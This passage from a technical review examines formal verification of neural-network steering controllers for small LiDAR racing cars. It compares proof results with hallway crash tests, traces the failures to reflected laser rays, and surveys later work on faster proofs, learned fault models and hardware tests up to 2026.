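The researchers seem to have meant only that controllers that drove well in the model usually drove well in a hallway that matched it, since they also note that the crashes were spread evenly across the networks. The results support this claim, but they support it equally for unverified controllers.

This experiment could hardly have shown a difference in safety between the verified and unverified controllers. The unverified controllers were those on which Verisig ran out of time, could not keep its error intervals small enough, or crashed. It had not found a counterexample for any of them. Three of the five unverified controllers in the draft were later verified, but their hardware results stayed the same. To test whether verification predicts safety, the experiment would also have needed controllers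 known to be unsafe in the model.

In the draft's figures for the uncovered hallway, verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs and unverified ones in 58%. But this advantage disappears within each learning algorithm. Among DDPG controllers, the verified ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs and the unverified ones in 20 of 40. Among TD3 controllers, both groups were safe in 90% of runs. The verified group did better overall only because it contained more TD3 controllers. In the published figures, verified DDPG controllers were safe in 14 of 40 runs and unverified ones in 8 of 20, so verification made no visible difference.

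Ten runs are enough to detect a large effect. The first DDPG controller in the table was safe in 9 of 10 runs with the surfaces covered and in none with them uncovered. The 95% confidence intervals for its success rate, roughly 55% to 100% and 0% to 31%, do not overlap. Both this controller and the one that was safe in only 2 of 10 uncovered runs had valid proofs.

The proofs also imply that the car never crashes, not just that it rarely does, if it starts in the verified range and behaves like the model. The verified controllers had six crashes in the 70 covered runs, so even this small sample shows that the model was missing something in the real hallway.

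### Rays that report empty space

The missing element was mainly reflection. When a surface deflects a laser ray, no signal returns to the sensor, and the LiDAR reports its maximum range, as if there were nothing in that direction. A wall 1 metre away can appear at least 5 metres away. A network that has learned to associate long distances with turns can mistake a few such rays for an opening in the wall. Covering surfaces did not eliminate all of these faults, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to the faults that were left.

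The rest of the LiDAR model was fairly accurate. With the car standing still at a known position, more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the prediction. The larger differences probably came from errors in measuring the car's heading. The proof assumed no sensor error, so even small differences violated its assumptions.

To check the explanation, the researchers went back to the simulation and removed five randomly chosen rays near the turn. They published the resulting success rates for four controllers, all of which have proofs in the paper.

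| Controller | Safe in simulation with five lost rays | Safe in the real uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Unlike the proofs, this simple test separated the weak controllers from the strong ones. Four controllers are too few to measure how well the test predicts real crashes, and the researchers chose the fault pattern after seeing the real scans. But a developer who knew about reflections could have run the test before the car drove.

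Even knowing the fault, the researchers could not train a network that coped with lost rays. They varied the starting conditions and added measurement noise during training, which are standard ways to prepare a controller for the real world. But a reflection can change a reading by several metres, far more than ordinary noise does. The researchers suggested trying networks with memory, which could compare a sudden gap in the wall with earlier scans.

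### Faster proofs and longer tracks

Two studies from 2021 improved the verification but kept the ideal LiDAR. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, reduced the growth of the error intervals. Part of that growth comes from enclosing a slanted set in an upright box. For example, if two readings always rise together from 0 to 1, the possible pairs form a diagonal line, but a box around that line also includes the impossible pair in which one reading is 0 and the other is 1. Verisig 2.0 rotates the coordinates so that the box fits more closely. When an error interval becomes too large, it also replaces the interval with a slightly larger set that it can describe by a polynomial alone, which slows later growth.

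On a 21-ray version of the car task with a starting range of 0.5 centimetres, the new tool took 3,411 seconds and the original took 52,021. The new tool was almost as fast on a single processor core as on 40, so nearly all the improvement came from the better method. The comparison did not cover versions with more rays.

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, removed the 7-second limit. They built tracks from five types of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. For each type, they proved that a car entering within a certain set of states leaves safely in a state from which it can enter any other segment. The same argument applies to each later segment, so the proof covers every track made from these segments, however long.

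The controller uses a separate network to work out from the LiDAR which type of segment the car is in. The proof doesn't assume that this network is always right. When the car is far from a turn, the network sometimes mistakes the turn for a straight, but the proof shows that the car still gets through the turn.

The proof for the four turns took about 36,500 hours of processor time, or about 19 days on the researchers' 80-core computer. The entry conditions are also very narrow. The car must be within a strip about 8 centimetres wide, its heading may be off by at most about a quarter of a degree, and its speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second. A real car would often fail to meet these conditions, even without LiDAR faults. The study tested the controller only in simulation.

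### Adding the faults to the model

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) addressed the reflections by training a network on 115 recorded runs from the 2019 experiments. The network predicts which rays will be lost at each position and heading. The model computes an ideal scan as before, then sets the rays the network predicts will be lost to their maximum range.

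They compared the real success rates of four controllers with their success rates in simulations that included these faults. The figures below are for the version of the fault model they later used for verification.

| Controller | Safe in reality | Safe in simulation with learned faults |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 90% | 98% |
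| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0% | 29% |

The model correctly predicts which controller is worst but overestimates its success rate. If the true rate were 29%, the chance of seeing no safe run in ten would be only about 3%. The 90% for the third controller matches the 2019 draft rather than the 5 of 10 in the published paper, so the draft's total of 76 safe runs may be correct. Waite and colleagues describe all four controllers as verified, but the published paper lists the first and last as unfinished.

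They kept the existing controllers and added a "denoiser", a small network meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the controller. They then proved that one TD3 controller with this denoiser gets safely round the turn under the learned fault model. The proof divided the 20-centimetre starting range into 8,236 pieces, and each piece took about three hours on average. The 2019 proof for the same controller needed only 40 pieces.

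This proof covers real reflections only as far as the learned model reproduces them. The model predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans, but this was measured on its training data because there were too few runs to set some aside for testing. At some points in the recorded runs, the controller's steering differed between the modelled and real scans by the full 30-degree range. The researchers left testing the verified system on the real car to future work.

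Geng and colleagues combine Verisig with the state-dependent error bounds described in the section on aircraft taxiing, so they don't need to model individual LiDAR rays. In their car, a neural network processes the LiDAR scan and an ordinary controller steers.

Using different bounds in different regions gives Verisig more cases to compute, because it must apply both bounds when the car could be in either of two regions. Geng and colleagues therefore group similar cases and enclose each group in one larger set, which makes long calculations feasible but false alarms more likely. The final guarantee has a confidence of 95%.

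### Hardware tests in 2026

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested verified controllers on a real pole-balancing cart and quadrotor drone. Their program trains a controller for a small region of starting states and checks it with random simulated runs. Any failure becomes a new training case. When a check finds no failures, the program enlarges the region and repeats. For the quadrotor, the final region was 224 times as large as one obtained by a standard mathematical proof.

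On the hardware, controllers from the end of this process did better than those from its first stage, although both groups had passed their statistical checks. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use. The size is more informative than the yes-or-no result in the racing car study. But the later controllers had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the comparison does not show how well region size alone predicts success.

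Other recent work on small cars relies on road tests without a proof for the whole system. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a learned safety filter that corrects a deliberately poor controller. A real car with this filter completed ten laps without a collision, averaging 1.07 metres per second. Even if the laps were independent, ten without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% per lap.

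In *RoboRacer Arena*, Clement, Poks and Bartocci (2026) used the F1/10 platform, now called RoboRacer, to compare controllers trained in two simulators. F1TENTH Gym is a flat simulator with a simple car model, while their RoboRacer Arena also simulates suspension, contact forces and shifts in the car's weight. In each simulator, a neural network learned to correct a conventional controller that follows a planned racing line. Both networks trained at a nominal speed of 1.5 metres per second and then drove the same real car at increasing speed settings.

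| Speed setting | Trained in F1TENTH Gym | Trained in RoboRacer Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | No crash | No crash |
| 3 m/s | Crashed after 9 laps | No crash |
| 4 m/s | Crashed after 8 laps | Completed 10 laps |
| 5 m/s | Crashed after 3 laps | Completed 10 laps |
| 6 m/s | No run | Completed 10 laps |

The controller from RoboRacer Arena also stayed closer to the racing line, with an average error of 9 centimetres, compared with 15 for the controller from Gym. But it took corners more slowly, at an average of 1.55 metres per second instead of 2.21, and the Gym controller had the faster best lap. Some of the Arena controller's advantage may therefore come from its lower speed and not from a more accurate model of the car.

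The simulators also used different rules for detecting a collision and ending a training run, which may have taught the networks different levels of caution. Clement and colleagues say that separate experiments are needed to isolate these effects. They tested only one controller from each simulator on the real car. The 30 crash-free laps at the three highest settings are still compatible with a crash rate of almost 10% per lap.

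Nobody has formally verified these controllers, and the methods from 2019 could not do it. Each network has 3,453 inputs, including three LiDAR scans of 1,080 rays each, whereas Verisig reached its limit at about 40 rays. The simple equations of motion in the 2019 proofs are also reliable only below about 5 metres per second, and the car has reached 6.7 in competition.
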